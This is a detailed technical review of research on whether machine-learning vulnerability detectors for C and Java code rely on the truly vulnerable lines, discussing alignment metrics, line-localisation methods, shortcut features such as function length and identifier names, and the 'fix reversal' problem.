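Developers want a detector to flag `set_name` because of its unchecked copy, since what it learned should then apply to other programs. If the warning depends on the null check instead, the detector was right by luck. To check, researchers compare a detector's importance scores with the ground-truth lines. Their results seem to conflict. A vulnerable line is often among the five or ten highest-scoring lines, but harmless lines receive most of the total score.

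### Early successes

In 2021, IVDetect's explanations, which come from GNNExplainer, pointed to the vulnerability in 67% of cases when they contained five statements. The rate rises with the number of statements. Li reports 5% for one, 30% for two, 54% for three and 73% for ten.

The test was lenient. An explanation counted as correct if it contained at least one statement that the security fix deleted or modified. If the fix added a statement, the explanation only had to contain a statement linked to the addition by data or control dependence. If links in both directions count, an explanation of `set_name` that contained only the logging call would count as correct, because the call depends on the added length check.

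The 67% also covers only vulnerable functions that the detector had caught, so false alarms don't affect it. In a separate test on BigVul, 23% of the functions that IVDetect flagged were vulnerable. Li also describes using the fixed statements as training labels for the interpretation step, although GNNExplainer doesn't normally need labels. If those labels shaped the explanations, the 67% partly reflects what the explainer learned about fixes, not what the detector relied on.

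In 2022, LineVul ranked lines by attention and reached a top-ten rate of 65%. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues reimplemented it and got 71.4% on BigVul. They think their rate was higher mainly because they had removed functions with incomplete line labels. On average, 19% of the top ten lines were vulnerable.

Top-ten rates are hard to interpret without knowing how long the functions are. In a 20-line function with one vulnerable line, a random ranking puts that line in the top ten half the time. With three vulnerable lines, at least one makes the top ten 89% of the time. In a 95-line function, these rates drop to 11% and 29%.

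### Detection Alignment

In October 2025, Pintore and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, Detection Alignment (DA), which takes every line's score into account. After adding up the token scores in each line, they rescale the line scores to between 0 and 1. Let r be a line's rescaled score, and let g be 1 if the line is vulnerable in the ground truth and 0 if it isn't. Then

DA = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

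with both sums running over all lines of the function. This is a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the size of two sets' overlap by the size of their union. The sets here are "fuzzy", meaning that a line can belong to one partially. A vulnerable line adds r to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, while a harmless line adds nothing to the top and r to the bottom. The formula therefore simplifies to

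DA = (total score of vulnerable lines) / (number of vulnerable lines + total score of harmless lines)

and equals 1 only if every vulnerable line scores 1 and every harmless line scores 0.

Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, LineVul and a small version of CodeT5 on each of three datasets, which gave them nine detectors. They tested all nine on BigVul because it has line labels. The table shows each detector's F1 score for whole functions and its average alignment under three of the four attribution methods they tried.

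| Training data | Model | F1 | DA, first-layer attention | DA, LRP | DA, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
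| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The detectors trained on BigVul had alignments of about 0.08 to 0.12, although two of them had F1 scores above 0.9. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct warnings are due to non-vulnerable lines. LineVul trained on PrimeVul is missing because its F1 score was below 0.01.

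The Devign rows cast doubt on what alignment measures. Only 1,055 of the 18,864 test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have an F1 score of about 0.11. The detectors trained on Devign score at most slightly higher, yet their alignment is as high as that of the accurate detectors. A detector can evidently reach an alignment of 0.12 without any ability to recognise vulnerable functions.

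In one of the paper's examples, the function `path_name` builds a file path and copies a name into a buffer with `strcpy` on line 14, the only ground-truth line. CodeBERT trained on Devign correctly flagged the function, but lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19, which include pointer arithmetic and a call to `memcpy`, had high first-layer attention scores. Alignment was low, at 0.042 (0.3538 / 8.3921). Of 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, 36 contain `strcpy` and 766 contain `memcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability.

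This explanation is plausible, but the counts don't establish it. `memcpy` may be just as common in Devign's safe functions, in which case it wouldn't help predict the label. A direct test would replace the `memcpy` call with an equivalent loop and check whether the probability fell. The scores are also less lopsided than the alignment suggests. With one vulnerable line, the denominator is 1 plus the total score of the harmless lines, so that total is 7.39. There are at least 18 harmless lines, so they average 0.41 or less. The `strcpy` line scored 0.35, close to the average for the function.

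### Why a good ranking can have low alignment

If the one vulnerable line in a 20-line function scores 1 and the other 19 lines score 0.3 each, the vulnerable line ranks first by a wide margin, but the alignment is only 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 1 / 6.7, or about 0.15. If every line scores 0.5 instead, the scores don't show where the flaw is, and the alignment is 0.5 / 10.5, or about 0.05. In this example, a perfect ranking therefore scores only 0.10 higher than a useless one. With three vulnerable lines instead of one, scoring every line 0.5 gives an alignment of 1.5 / 11.5, or about 0.13, which is higher than the average for any of the BigVul detectors.

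This explains how LineVul can succeed on the top-ten test and still have an alignment of 0.12. The top-ten test depends only on the order of the lines, while alignment depends on the total score of the harmless lines, which grows with the length of the function. To reach an alignment of 0.5 in the 20-line example, the harmless lines would need an average score of about 0.05.

It isn't obvious that a good detector should concentrate its scores that much. Recognising the flaw in `set_name` requires noticing that line 2 measures the string and that nothing compares its length with the buffer's size before line 4. If the ground truth contains only line 4, a detector that gives full scores to lines 2 and 4 and zero to the rest has an alignment of 0.5, and any weight on the null check would lower it further.

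Several other choices affect the averages:

- A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0. A detector that catches 87% of the vulnerable functions, with an alignment of 0.14 on those, averages 0.12.
- Many of the functions were too long for the input window. If all the vulnerable lines come after the cut, the alignment is 0 whatever the detector relied on.
- Pintore and colleagues give the range for the rescaled scores but not the formula. Suppose the vulnerable line has a raw score of 10 and the 19 others have 9. Subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range gives an alignment of 1. Dividing by the maximum gives about 0.06.

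Missed functions can't explain the tiny values for PrimeVul. An F1 score of 0.17 requires the detector to catch at least 9% of the vulnerable functions. If CodeBERT had an ordinary alignment of 0.12 on those functions and zero on the rest, it would average about 0.011, which is about 250 times the reported value. Until someone explains this gap, the PrimeVul rows are weak evidence about what detectors rely on.

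Pintore and colleagues are probably right that harmless lines receive most of the score. But that would be true of almost any detector on a function with many harmless lines, and it doesn't mean the detector ignores the vulnerable ones. A fairer measure would compare the average scores of vulnerable and harmless lines in the same function.

Marchetto (2024), in *Can explainability and deep-learning be used for localizing vulnerabilities in source code?*, applied SHAP to two vulnerability detectors for Java code, averaged the token scores within each statement, and selected every statement that scored at least 60% of the function's average. JavaBERT, a transformer, detected vulnerable functions with an F1 score of 0.88, but for vulnerable statements its F1 score was 0.41 and its balanced accuracy was 0.56. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable statements selected and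 the share of harmless statements left out, so guessing gives 0.50. VulDeePecker, an older recurrent network, had a balanced accuracy of 0.51 for statements. These results support the pessimistic reading better than the alignment scores do, though they depend on SHAP and on an arbitrary threshold.

### The fix often leaves the dangerous statement alone

All these tests use lines from security fixes as the ground truth. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (*SBVUL*, 2026) measured how often those lines are the ones an attacker exploits. They took 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and had a large language model propose the exploitable statements, using the description of the vulnerability and the fix. Two of the researchers then checked every function by hand. The fixes modified only 37% of the 380 exploitable statements. In 113 of the 200 functions, the fix changed no exploitable statements,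 typically because it added a check before them.

A detector that relied entirely on exploitable statements would therefore often have low alignment with the lines a fix changed. The ground truth for `path_name` marks the dangerous `strcpy`, but in many other functions it would mark other lines or none. Even the better labels can't capture some vulnerabilities. Pinzger and colleagues replaced four functions in which the vulnerability was a missing statement whose effect appears only in other functions, so there was no line to mark.

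### Dangerous operations and buggy paths

Some researchers start from what a program analyst would look at instead of from fixes. The 2023 paper *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* compares detectors with two such standards. The first is a list of potentially vulnerable statements, meaning operations where a flaw could occur, including calls that allocate or free memory, string functions, array and pointer accesses, and arithmetic. Lines 2 and 4 of `set_name` would qualify because `strlen` and `strcpy` are on the list. The second is the buggy path, a sequence of statements leading to an error. The researchers took these paths from Infer, a static analyser whose reports also supplied the labels for D2A, one of their datasets.

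They fine-tuned CodeBERT, LineVul, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, another pre-trained code model, on four datasets. To measure agreement, they counted the tokens in the potentially vulnerable statements, selected the same number of tokens with the highest importance scores, and divided the overlap of the two sets by their union. If m of k tokens overlap, the result is

m / (2k − m)

An alignment of 10% therefore means that about 18% of the top tokens fall in potentially vulnerable statements, and an alignment of 20% means that about 33% do.

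The median alignment was between 10% and 20%, whether the researchers averaged four attribution methods or used attention weights. Some attention heads reached up to 40% on BigVul and 50% on D2A. For buggy paths, the median under the attribution methods was 5% or less, which is more surprising because a detector trained on D2A could in principle reproduce the labels by following the paths. However, D2A functions have an average of about five overlapping paths, and the study compares the detector with each path separately, so a detector that followed one path perfectly would still score badly on the others.

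The paper doesn't compare these figures with chance. If potentially vulnerable statements made up 30% of a function's tokens, random scores would give an alignment of about 18%, which is within the range the detectors reached. Alignment was also higher where detectors were more accurate, but this pattern comes mostly from comparing datasets. The datasets with high scores have roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, which makes a high F1 score easier to achieve.

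The researchers then tried two ways to make the detectors use the potentially vulnerable statements. In the more successful one, they copied up to 100 tokens of these statements to the front of the input and fine-tuned the models again. F1 scores rose in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The average change was a gain of 1.8 points, and the largest was 9.57 points, for UniXcoder on D2A. All four models improved on ReVeal, a dataset of bugs from Chrome and Debian, but only one improved on BigVul. In the other method, they put marker tokens around every token of these statements. This helped in seven combinations but reduced CodeT5's F1 score on Devign from 58.8 to 4.7, possibly because the markers pushed too much of the original code out of the input window.

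The gains suggest that the original detectors had left useful information in these statements unused. Alignment also rose by 36% to 111% under the attribution methods, which the researchers call strong evidence that the models learned to use the statements. But much of the increase could be automatic, because the copies at the front also counted as potentially vulnerable statements. If these statements took up 100 of 500 tokens before copying and 200 of 500 after, random scores would give an alignment of 11% before and 25% after, an increase of 125%. Higher alignment also didn't guarantee better detection, since CodeBERT's alignment rose on BigVul while its F1 score fell by 2.5 points.

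### Statements that trigger a flaw and statements that fix it

*SliceLocator* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes triggering statements, where a vulnerability takes effect, from fixing statements, which a fix changes. The paper argues that detectors learn mainly about the fixing statements. Training data contains vulnerable and repaired versions of similar code, and the triggering statement appears in both, so it does little to help a detector tell them apart. In `set_name`, for example, the `strcpy` call would still be there after somebody added the length check.

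To test whether vulnerability detectors rely on the vulnerable lines, one study occluded each line in turn and compared the fall in predicted probability for fixing statements with the largest fall for any other line.

| Detector | Fall for fixing statements | Largest fall for another line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Devign | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Reveal | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| IVDetect | 0.13 | 0.10 |

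The experiment measures changes in the prediction directly, so it is better evidence of reliance than attention weights are. It is also the most favourable result for the detectors, because the statements that distinguish vulnerable from repaired code influenced the prediction more than any other line. But the code comes from SARD, a public collection of mostly synthetic test programs, where the two versions of a program may differ in little else. Real functions contain many more features that could predict the label.

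SliceLocator uses this sensitivity to find the triggering statement. It works in four steps:

1. Find every operation in the function that could trigger a flaw: library calls, array and pointer accesses, and arithmetic.
2. From each one, trace backwards through the dependence graph to produce paths of limited length.
3. Run the detector on each path alone, as if it were a whole function.
4. Choose the path with the highest score.

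If p(G) is the probability for the full function and p(g) is the probability for the path, the path's score is

1 − (p(G) − p(g))

Since p(G) is the same for every path in a function, the method picks the path that looks most vulnerable on its own. It therefore searches for a sufficient set, but only among paths that end at a dangerous operation.

With four graph detectors, the chosen paths contained about 87% to 89% of the triggering statements. The next table gives the average share of each kind of statement that each method found when limited to seven statements. Of the five attribution methods compared, GradCAM was the best at finding triggering statements and DeepLift at finding fixing statements.

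| Method | Triggering statements found | Fixing statements found |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 76% | 56% |
| DeepLift | 40% | 64% |
| Random path | 74% | 39% |
| SliceLocator | 89% | 87% |

The most informative comparison is with choosing a path at random, without using the detector. This already finds 74% of the triggering statements, because every path ends at a suspicious operation. Using the detector to choose the path raises that figure by only 16 percentage points. It raises the figure for fixing statements by 48 points, which fits the argument that detectors respond mainly to what a fix changes. SliceLocator's success at finding triggering statements therefore comes more from the analysis that generates the paths than from the detector's reliance on those statements.

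Cheng, Wang and colleagues used synthetic code because they considered the line labels in real datasets too unreliable. The detectors were also 95% to 98% accurate on this code, so the results may not apply to real projects.

### Finding the lines without explaining the detector

Another response is to predict vulnerable lines directly instead of deriving them from a function-level prediction. *DCVD* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on function labels and line labels together. One output classifies the function, and another scores each token. The model averages the token scores within each line, and training uses the line labels to correct the resulting line scores.

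LocVul, by Kalouptsoglou and colleagues, uses two separate models. CodeBERT flags the function, and CodeT5 generates the lines that it predicts to be vulnerable. If a generated line doesn't exist in the function, the system replaces it with the most similar line that does. On BigVul, LocVul put a vulnerable line in the top ten for 82.8% of functions, compared with 71.4% for attention. In about 60% of vulnerable functions, the generated lines matched the ground truth exactly. The advantage over attention was much smaller when the researchers pooled all the lines in the test set. The top 1% of lines then contained 29.8% of the vulnerable ones with LocVul and 28.6% with attention.

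*X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) audited a similar pipeline, with stricter rules to keep duplicate code out of the test set. Le and Huynh found that 90.83% of the lines CodeT5 generated didn't match any source line, even after normalisation. Matching each generated line to the source line with the most similar text gave a top-one accuracy of 83.79%, but they couldn't establish that this was better than using the generated text directly. The 90.83% is hard to reconcile with LocVul's 60% of exact matches. Le and Huynh did not keep the individual outputs, so nobody can check whether differences in the data or in the matching explain the discrepancy.

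Kalouptsoglou and colleagues see an advantage in separating the two models, because the line model doesn't inherit misleading patterns from the detector. However, the lines it identifies no longer explain the detector's warning. If `memcpy` led the detector to flag `path_name` and the line model then identified the `strcpy` call, the developer would get a useful answer but wouldn't learn that the detector had relied on `memcpy`. The line model may also have learned its own shortcuts from BigVul's labels.

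SBVUL goes further and uses no trained detector. One language-model agent explores the function and its repository and proposes exploitable statements. A second agent traces the control and data flow around each proposed statement and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. The system flags a function if the second agent confirms at least one statement, so it locates a vulnerability before it labels the function. Across four models, the first agent named a correct statement in 56% to 77% of the vulnerable functions. The second agent confirmed a correct statement, with an explanation that a language-model judge accepted, in 26% to 73%. Opus 5.5 did best, but the comparison may favour it because it had also proposed the ground-truth statements, which the researchers revised for only six functions.

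The agents also confirmed statements in 23% to 61% of the repaired functions. Pinzger and colleagues count all of these as errors. In many cases, the repair leaves the dangerous operation in place and only adds a check that makes it safe. An agent can therefore identify the right operation in the vulnerable version but fail to recognise that a check protects it in the repaired version.

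## If not the vulnerable lines, what do vulnerability detectors respond to?

If a correct warning doesn't depend on the vulnerable lines, the detector may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with why the label is true. Importance scores can suggest a shortcut, but editing the code tests for one more directly. Researchers have removed the flaw or applied the security fix to see whether the prediction changes, and renamed variables or added useless text to see whether it stays the same.

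### Shrinking the code until the flaw is gone

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used delta debugging to shrink functions that a detector had correctly labelled vulnerable. Every shortened version had to compile, keep the "vulnerable" prediction, and contain either the original flaw or no flaw. When they could remove no more code, they checked whether the flaw remained, mainly with the static analyser Infer. If it was gone, the detector could reach the same label without it.

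They summarised the results in a measure called signal-aware recall. Ordinary recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector catches. Signal-aware recall counts a catch only if the flaw survives the shrinking:

signal-aware recall = (caught functions whose shortest version still has the flaw) / (all vulnerable functions)

If a detector catches 96 of 100 vulnerable functions and the flaw survives in 60 of them, its recall is 96% and its signal-aware recall is 60%.

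Suneja and colleagues tested a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network on each of three datasets: Juliet; s-bAbI, a set of small generated C programs in which the only flaw is a buffer overflow; and real code from five GitHub projects, including OpenSSL and FFmpeg.

| Dataset | Recall of the three networks | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95.4–99.7% | 58.4–62.7% |
| Juliet | 98.6–99.9% | 76.0–77.0% |
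| GitHub code | 54.9–69.8% | 46.2–60.8% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from the high 90s to around 60, comes from s-bAbI, the simplest of the three datasets. On real code the fall was about nine points, and the flaw remained in 84% to 87% of the catches. Some of those flaws presumably remained regardless of what the network relied on, because about 13% of the convolutional network's catches on GitHub code could not be shrunk at all due to compilation failures.

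The three networks work very differently, but they caught almost the same functions on the two artificial datasets. The overlap was 95% on s-bAbI and 97% on Juliet, compared with 49% on GitHub code. This suggests that the artificial datasets contain patterns that almost any network will pick up.

Suneja and colleagues describe signal-aware recall as an upper bound, because delta debugging can stop before it reaches the smallest possible fragment, and a smaller one might lack the flaw. But the measure can also understate how often a detector recognises flaws. As with the either-detector, the search may delete an overflow and keep a harmless loop when either alone would have preserved the prediction. If the flaw is missing from the final fragment, the detector didn't need it for that prediction, but may still be able to recognise it.

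### Counting variables and loops

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that received only 23 numbers about each function instead of its code. The numbers were computed from the function's syntax tree and included counts of local variables, loops, `goto` statements and pointer dereferences. On PrimeVul, this classifier had an F1 score of 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best of five fine-tuned language models, and 4.4% for random guessing. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach over 90% of the metric classifier's score.

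Two classifiers can have equal scores and still catch different functions, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for a closer connection. Three of their tests were observational. First, they used linear regression to predict the metrics from each model's internal vectors, which worked well for most metrics. For the number of syntax-tree nodes, the regression explained 91% of the variance with UniXcoder and 80% with CodeGen 2.5, a model with about seven billion parameters. Second, they gave the metrics to the models' classifiers as extra input, which changed the F1 score by less than 0.14 points on average. Third, the models' predictions correlated with the metrics.

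The fourth test was meant as an intervention. For each function, the researchers retrieved the previous and next versions from the project's history. They recorded the change in the model's prediction, Δy, and the changes in the 23 metrics, then fitted a linear regression that predicts Δy from the metric changes. If Δs is the regression's prediction, the explained variance is

R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − mean of Δy)²

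R² is 1 if the metric changes predict every change in the model's output exactly, and 0 if they predict no better than guessing the average change every time. R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT (another model of CodeBERT's size) and 0.25 for LineVul. For the two larger models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, it was close to 0.

Weissberg and colleagues call this a causal dependence. The evidence is stronger than the correlations because it compares each function with another version of itself. But a real commit changes many things together. One that adds a loop also adds names and calls, and may introduce or repair a flaw. The R² values measure how closely predictions follow the metrics when programmers edit code, but they don't establish that the metrics cause the change. Even for UniXcoder, the metrics leave more than half of the variance unexplained.

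The researchers offer two explanations for the values near 0. The larger models may analyse code in a more sophisticated way, or they may rely on simple features not among the 23. The researchers favour the second because better analysis should lead to better detection, and CodeGen 2.5 (18.6%) and StarCoder 2 (17.1%) had lower F1 scores than UniXcoder. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model can perform a complex analysis that doesn't help with this task. Information found in a model's internal vectors also may not affect its predictions, since CodeGen 2.5's vectors contain accurate information about function size, yet its predictions don't follow changes in the metrics.

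### Names, white space and dead code

*Are We Learning the Right Features?* lists four kinds of "spurious feature", its term for code features that falsely correlate with the label. Identifier names and code formatting apply to detectors that read tokens. The other two apply to graph detectors, which may respond to the mere presence of extra nodes or extra edges. To test the graph detectors, the researchers added either an empty print statement or `if(0==1) return;`, whose condition never holds, at the start of each function. Neither edit affects whether the code is vulnerable. They trained and tested the detectors on SARD, the mostly synthetic collection.

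| Edit | Detector | Change in precision (points) | Change in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename identifiers | LineVul | −67.7 | −0.4 |
| Rename identifiers | SySeVR | −6.7 | −10.4 |
| Add an empty print statement | ReVeal | −3.4 | −18.4 |
| Add an empty print statement | DeepWukong | −3.9 | −0.7 |
| Add a condition that never holds | ReVeal | −3.9 | −21.4 |
| Add a condition that never holds | DeepWukong | −1.1 | −29.0 |

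LineVul still caught nearly all the vulnerable functions after the renaming, but its precision fell sharply, so it must have flagged many safe functions that it had previously classified correctly. It had apparently used the original names as evidence of safety. SySeVR replaces the programmer's names with neutral symbols before training, which probably explains why its performance dropped less. Names in artificial code can reveal the label, as in one of Suneja and colleagues' Juliet examples, where the flawed function is named `bad`.

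The result for the condition that never holds probably comes from the data. In 326 SARD files, the repaired version contains a condition that can't be true, such as `if(5!=5)`. A graph detector can learn to associate the resulting control edge with repaired code, and may then classify a vulnerable function with a similar edge as non-vulnerable. Both graph edits had almost no effect on DeepDFA, a graph detector that uses only data flow.

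Changing the indentation lowered LineVul's and SySeVR's precision and recall by less than half a point, but white space could matter much more on another dataset. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original BigVul, 59% of the functions that security fixes changed have trailing spaces, compared with 2.3% of the unchanged functions. If those rates apply to BigVul's 10,000 or so vulnerable and 177,000 non-vulnerable functions, a rule that flags every function with trailing spaces would have an F1 score of about 0.59 without using any of the code. Bian and colleagues removed the spaces before training, but a detector trained on the original files could use them if its tokenizer preserves white space.

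*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports that, on real code from Devign, edits that preserve a program's behaviour changed the predictions of two detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, in 49% of cases. This shows that the predictions are unstable, but it doesn't identify a shortcut that the detectors rely on. Detectors are not very accurate on Devign, and many of its functions may score so close to the decision threshold that any edit could change the predicted label.

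Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether adding edited functions to the training data fixes the problem, using 11 kinds of edit, six detectors and two datasets. Training on one kind of edit restored 69.0% and 66.2% of the lost performance when the test functions had the same kind. When the test functions had a different kind, performance fell further, by an average of 30.2% and 77.5%. The detectors had adapted to the particular edit instead of learning to disregard irrelevant changes in general.

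### Comparing a function with its repaired version

A security fix provides a natural experiment because the versions of the function before and after the fix share most of their text but differ in the flaw. Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a set of 26,200 C functions from Devign, half vulnerable and half the repaired versions. They tested six detectors that were among the best on the CodeXGLUE vulnerability benchmark. After ordinary training, the detectors' average accuracy on these pairs was worse than random guessing.

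Let c be the share of pairs in which the detector labels both versions correctly, and r the share in which it labels both wrongly, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one. In every other pair, both versions get the same label, so one is right and one is wrong. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + (c − r)/2

A detector that always gives both versions the same label therefore has an accuracy of exactly 50%. Accuracy below 50% means that fixing the code changes the label from safe to vulnerable more often than from vulnerable to safe.

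The share of pairs, each a vulnerable function and its fixed version, that a detector labels correctly can be misleading on its own. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) compares detectors with a random one that flags every function with the same probability p. This random detector labels p(1 − p) of the pairs correctly, which is 25% at p = 0.5, and reverses the labels on an equal share. Subtracting the reversed share from the correct share removes this effect of chance. The difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of 68 language models. For 64 of the models, the two versions received the same answer more often than they would if the answers were independent, so the predictions depended heavily on text that the fix had not changed.

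### Why repaired functions can look riskier

Bian and colleagues call it a "fix reversal" when a detector assigns the repaired version of a program a higher probability of being vulnerable than the original. In one case, a ZIP parser in the operating system SerenityOS could read past the end of its buffer because it did not check two length fields. The fix added the checks, but CodeBERT classified the vulnerable version as safe and the repaired one as vulnerable.

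The researchers' measure, PairRank, is the percentage of pairs in which a detector gives the vulnerable version the higher probability, with ties counted as half. On PrimeVul, all four standard detectors scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and they did worse when the fix had made the function much longer. To find out why, Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer and inserted unrelated comments into the vulnerable version. They first added enough to make the two versions equally long, then enough to make the vulnerable version longer by the original difference.

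| Detector | All 564 test pairs | Fix adds over 15% | 133 pairs, unedited | Equal length | Vulnerable version longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 41.9% | 25.8% | 12% | 83% | 91% |
| UniXcoder | 42.7% | 28.0% | 28% | 49% | 59% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 45.6% | 31.9% | 22% | 56% | 70% |
| CodeT5 | 42.3% | 19.2% | 19% | 77% | 89% |

Comments can't make a program vulnerable, but adding them raised the predicted probability enough to reverse most of the rankings. When the researchers added the same comments to both versions as a control, PairRank stayed between 20% and 33%, so the difference in length mattered more than the presence of comments.

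The training data encourages this shortcut. In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth, and 81.1% of fixes lengthened the function. The natural repair of `set_name` adds 11 tokens to the function's 47, a 23% increase that puts it in the group where CodeBERT ranked only about a quarter of pairs correctly.

Length is only part of the explanation, because the inserted text seems to have an effect of its own. When the researchers equalised the lengths with rows of hyphens, PairRank was 28% for CodeBERT and 24% for GraphCodeBERT, far below the results with real comments. With unused variable declarations, it was 71% for CodeBERT and 48% for GraphCodeBERT. "A longer function looks riskier" is therefore only an approximation of what these detectors learned.

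BigVul is an exception. CodeBERT trained on it had a PairRank of 60.2%, or 82% for fixes that added over 15% to the function. In this version of BigVul, the training data included the repaired version of 98% of the vulnerable functions, labelled safe. When Bian and colleagues removed those repaired versions and retrained CodeBERT, PairRank fell to 47.8% but the F1 score stayed at 0.572, so an ordinary accuracy score would not show that the two detectors respond differently to repairs.

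### Do the remedies direct detectors to the right statements?

Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues followed their 2020 study with a remedy in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (2021). They used delta debugging to shorten the training programs, added every shortened version that compiled to the training set, and labelled each by whether it still contained the original flaw. This raised signal awareness by a factor of up to 4.8. The simpler method of presenting training programs in order of increasing complexity raised it by up to 32%.

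The shortened programs may help a network distinguish the flaw from the code around it, since some keep the flaw and others don't. But they also closely resemble the test fragments, because the same deletion procedure produces both. Part of the improvement could come from practice with fragments and involve little change in how the detector treats complete functions.

*Mitigating fix reversal* proposes CFVul, which changes a detector in three ways. It reads long functions in overlapping windows so that it doesn't miss fixes beyond CodeBERT's input limit. During training, it penalises the detector whenever the repaired version of a function scores close to or above the vulnerable version. It also takes the function's length as a separate input, but when it makes a prediction, it replaces the real length with each of 32 fixed reference lengths and averages the results.

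With CFVul, CodeBERT's PairRank on PrimeVul rose from 41.9% to 59.4%. For fixes that lengthen the code by more than 15%, it rose to 48.4%. CodeBERT's F1 score fell from 0.225 to 0.193, because length had helped it predict the labels. Increasing the weight of the training penalty raised PairRank to 64.3% but lowered the F1 score to 0.154.

Bian and colleagues did not compute importance scores for individual statements, but their padding experiment helps to show what improved. When comments made the two versions equally long, PairRank was 83% for the original CodeBERT and 80% with CFVul, so the detector did not get better at recognising the content of a fix. It improved because it responded less to length. CodeBERT gave a vulnerable function a higher probability than its own padded copy in 2% of cases, and CFVul did so in 26%. The padding changes nothing relevant, so an ideal detector would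 favour neither.

The largest reported improvement comes from Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*. They took PrimeVul functions labeled CWE-20 (improper input validation) and had GPT-4o-mini make a small edit to each one that reverses its label. In one example, the model made a safe function vulnerable by passing unchecked user input to a command. They then trained a Devign-based graph network on different mixtures of original and rewritten functions, and used the explanation tool Illuminati to score the parts of each graph.

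| Original / rewritten code in training | Accuracy | Pairs labelled correctly | Distance between the classes' average importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.00061 |
| 60 / 40 | 97.8% | 93.7% | 0.00010 |
| 50 / 50 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 0.00160 |

The last column gives the distance between the average importance scores of safe and vulnerable functions. Egea and colleagues consider a larger distance better and emphasise the 50/50 result. But the most accurate detector, trained on the 60/40 mixture, produced a smaller distance than the one trained without rewritten code. They also measured the variation in importance scores within each class, which hardly changed with any mixture. Neither measure compares the scores with the vulnerable lines.

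The evidence that importance moved to relevant statements comes from only one function, `param_get_mode`, which uses an unchecked number to select an entry from a table of names. The researchers removed one graph node at a time and recorded how the importance of the others changed. When the training data contained no rewritten code, the most influential node was `EPERM`, a standard error code. With the 50/50 mixture, removing the table lookup clearly changed the importance of other nodes. This is encouraging, but the test measures how importance scores depend on each other, not how the prediction depends on the lookup.

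A classifier could also achieve high accuracy just by recognising GPT-4o-mini's edits, because in 13,349 of the 13,778 pairs the original is safe and the rewritten version is vulnerable. If the test set has the same proportions, a classifier that called every original safe and every edited function vulnerable would label about 97% of the pairs correctly. Egea and colleagues discouraged this shortcut by repeating training examples until both labels were equally common in the original and the rewritten code. But they had only 429 vulnerable originals, few enough for a network to memorise. Testing VISION on vulnerable functions that people wrote would show whether it removed a shortcut or introduced a new one.

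### When surrounding code is real evidence

Fixes often leave the dangerous statement alone, so it isn't always a mistake for a detector to rely on unchanged code. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* shows a SARD pair in which both versions copy ten integers with the same `memcpy` call. The vulnerable version allocates 10 bytes for them, and the repaired version allocates enough for ten integers. The fix changes only the allocation, but nothing would overflow without the `memcpy` call, so it is reasonable for a detector to give weight to both statements.

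The same defence applies to an example that Suneja and colleagues present as a failure. The original program copies characters from an array of 11 into a buffer of 10. The shortened version no longer does the copying, but the convolutional network still predicts "vulnerable". This version has no overflow, but it still declares the array and the buffer with their mismatched sizes. The detector may have been responding to that mismatch, which is part of what causes the overflow in the original program.

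The evidence that decides whether a function is vulnerable is often outside the function. For example, `set_name` doesn't show that `u->name` holds 16 bytes, which is specified in the structure's definition. According to Bian and colleagues' summary of *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), Risse, Liu and Böhme found that most functions in the data they examined can't be judged without more context. Without that context, a detector has to estimate the risk from indirect signs, such as the function's length. Length may help a reviewer decide what to read first, but a reviewer can sort functions by length without a neural network.

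Shared context can explain why a detector gives the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function the same label, but not why the repaired version would get a higher probability of being vulnerable, or why adding unrelated comments raises that probability. Those errors require a feature that changes with the edit and shifts the prediction in the wrong direction.

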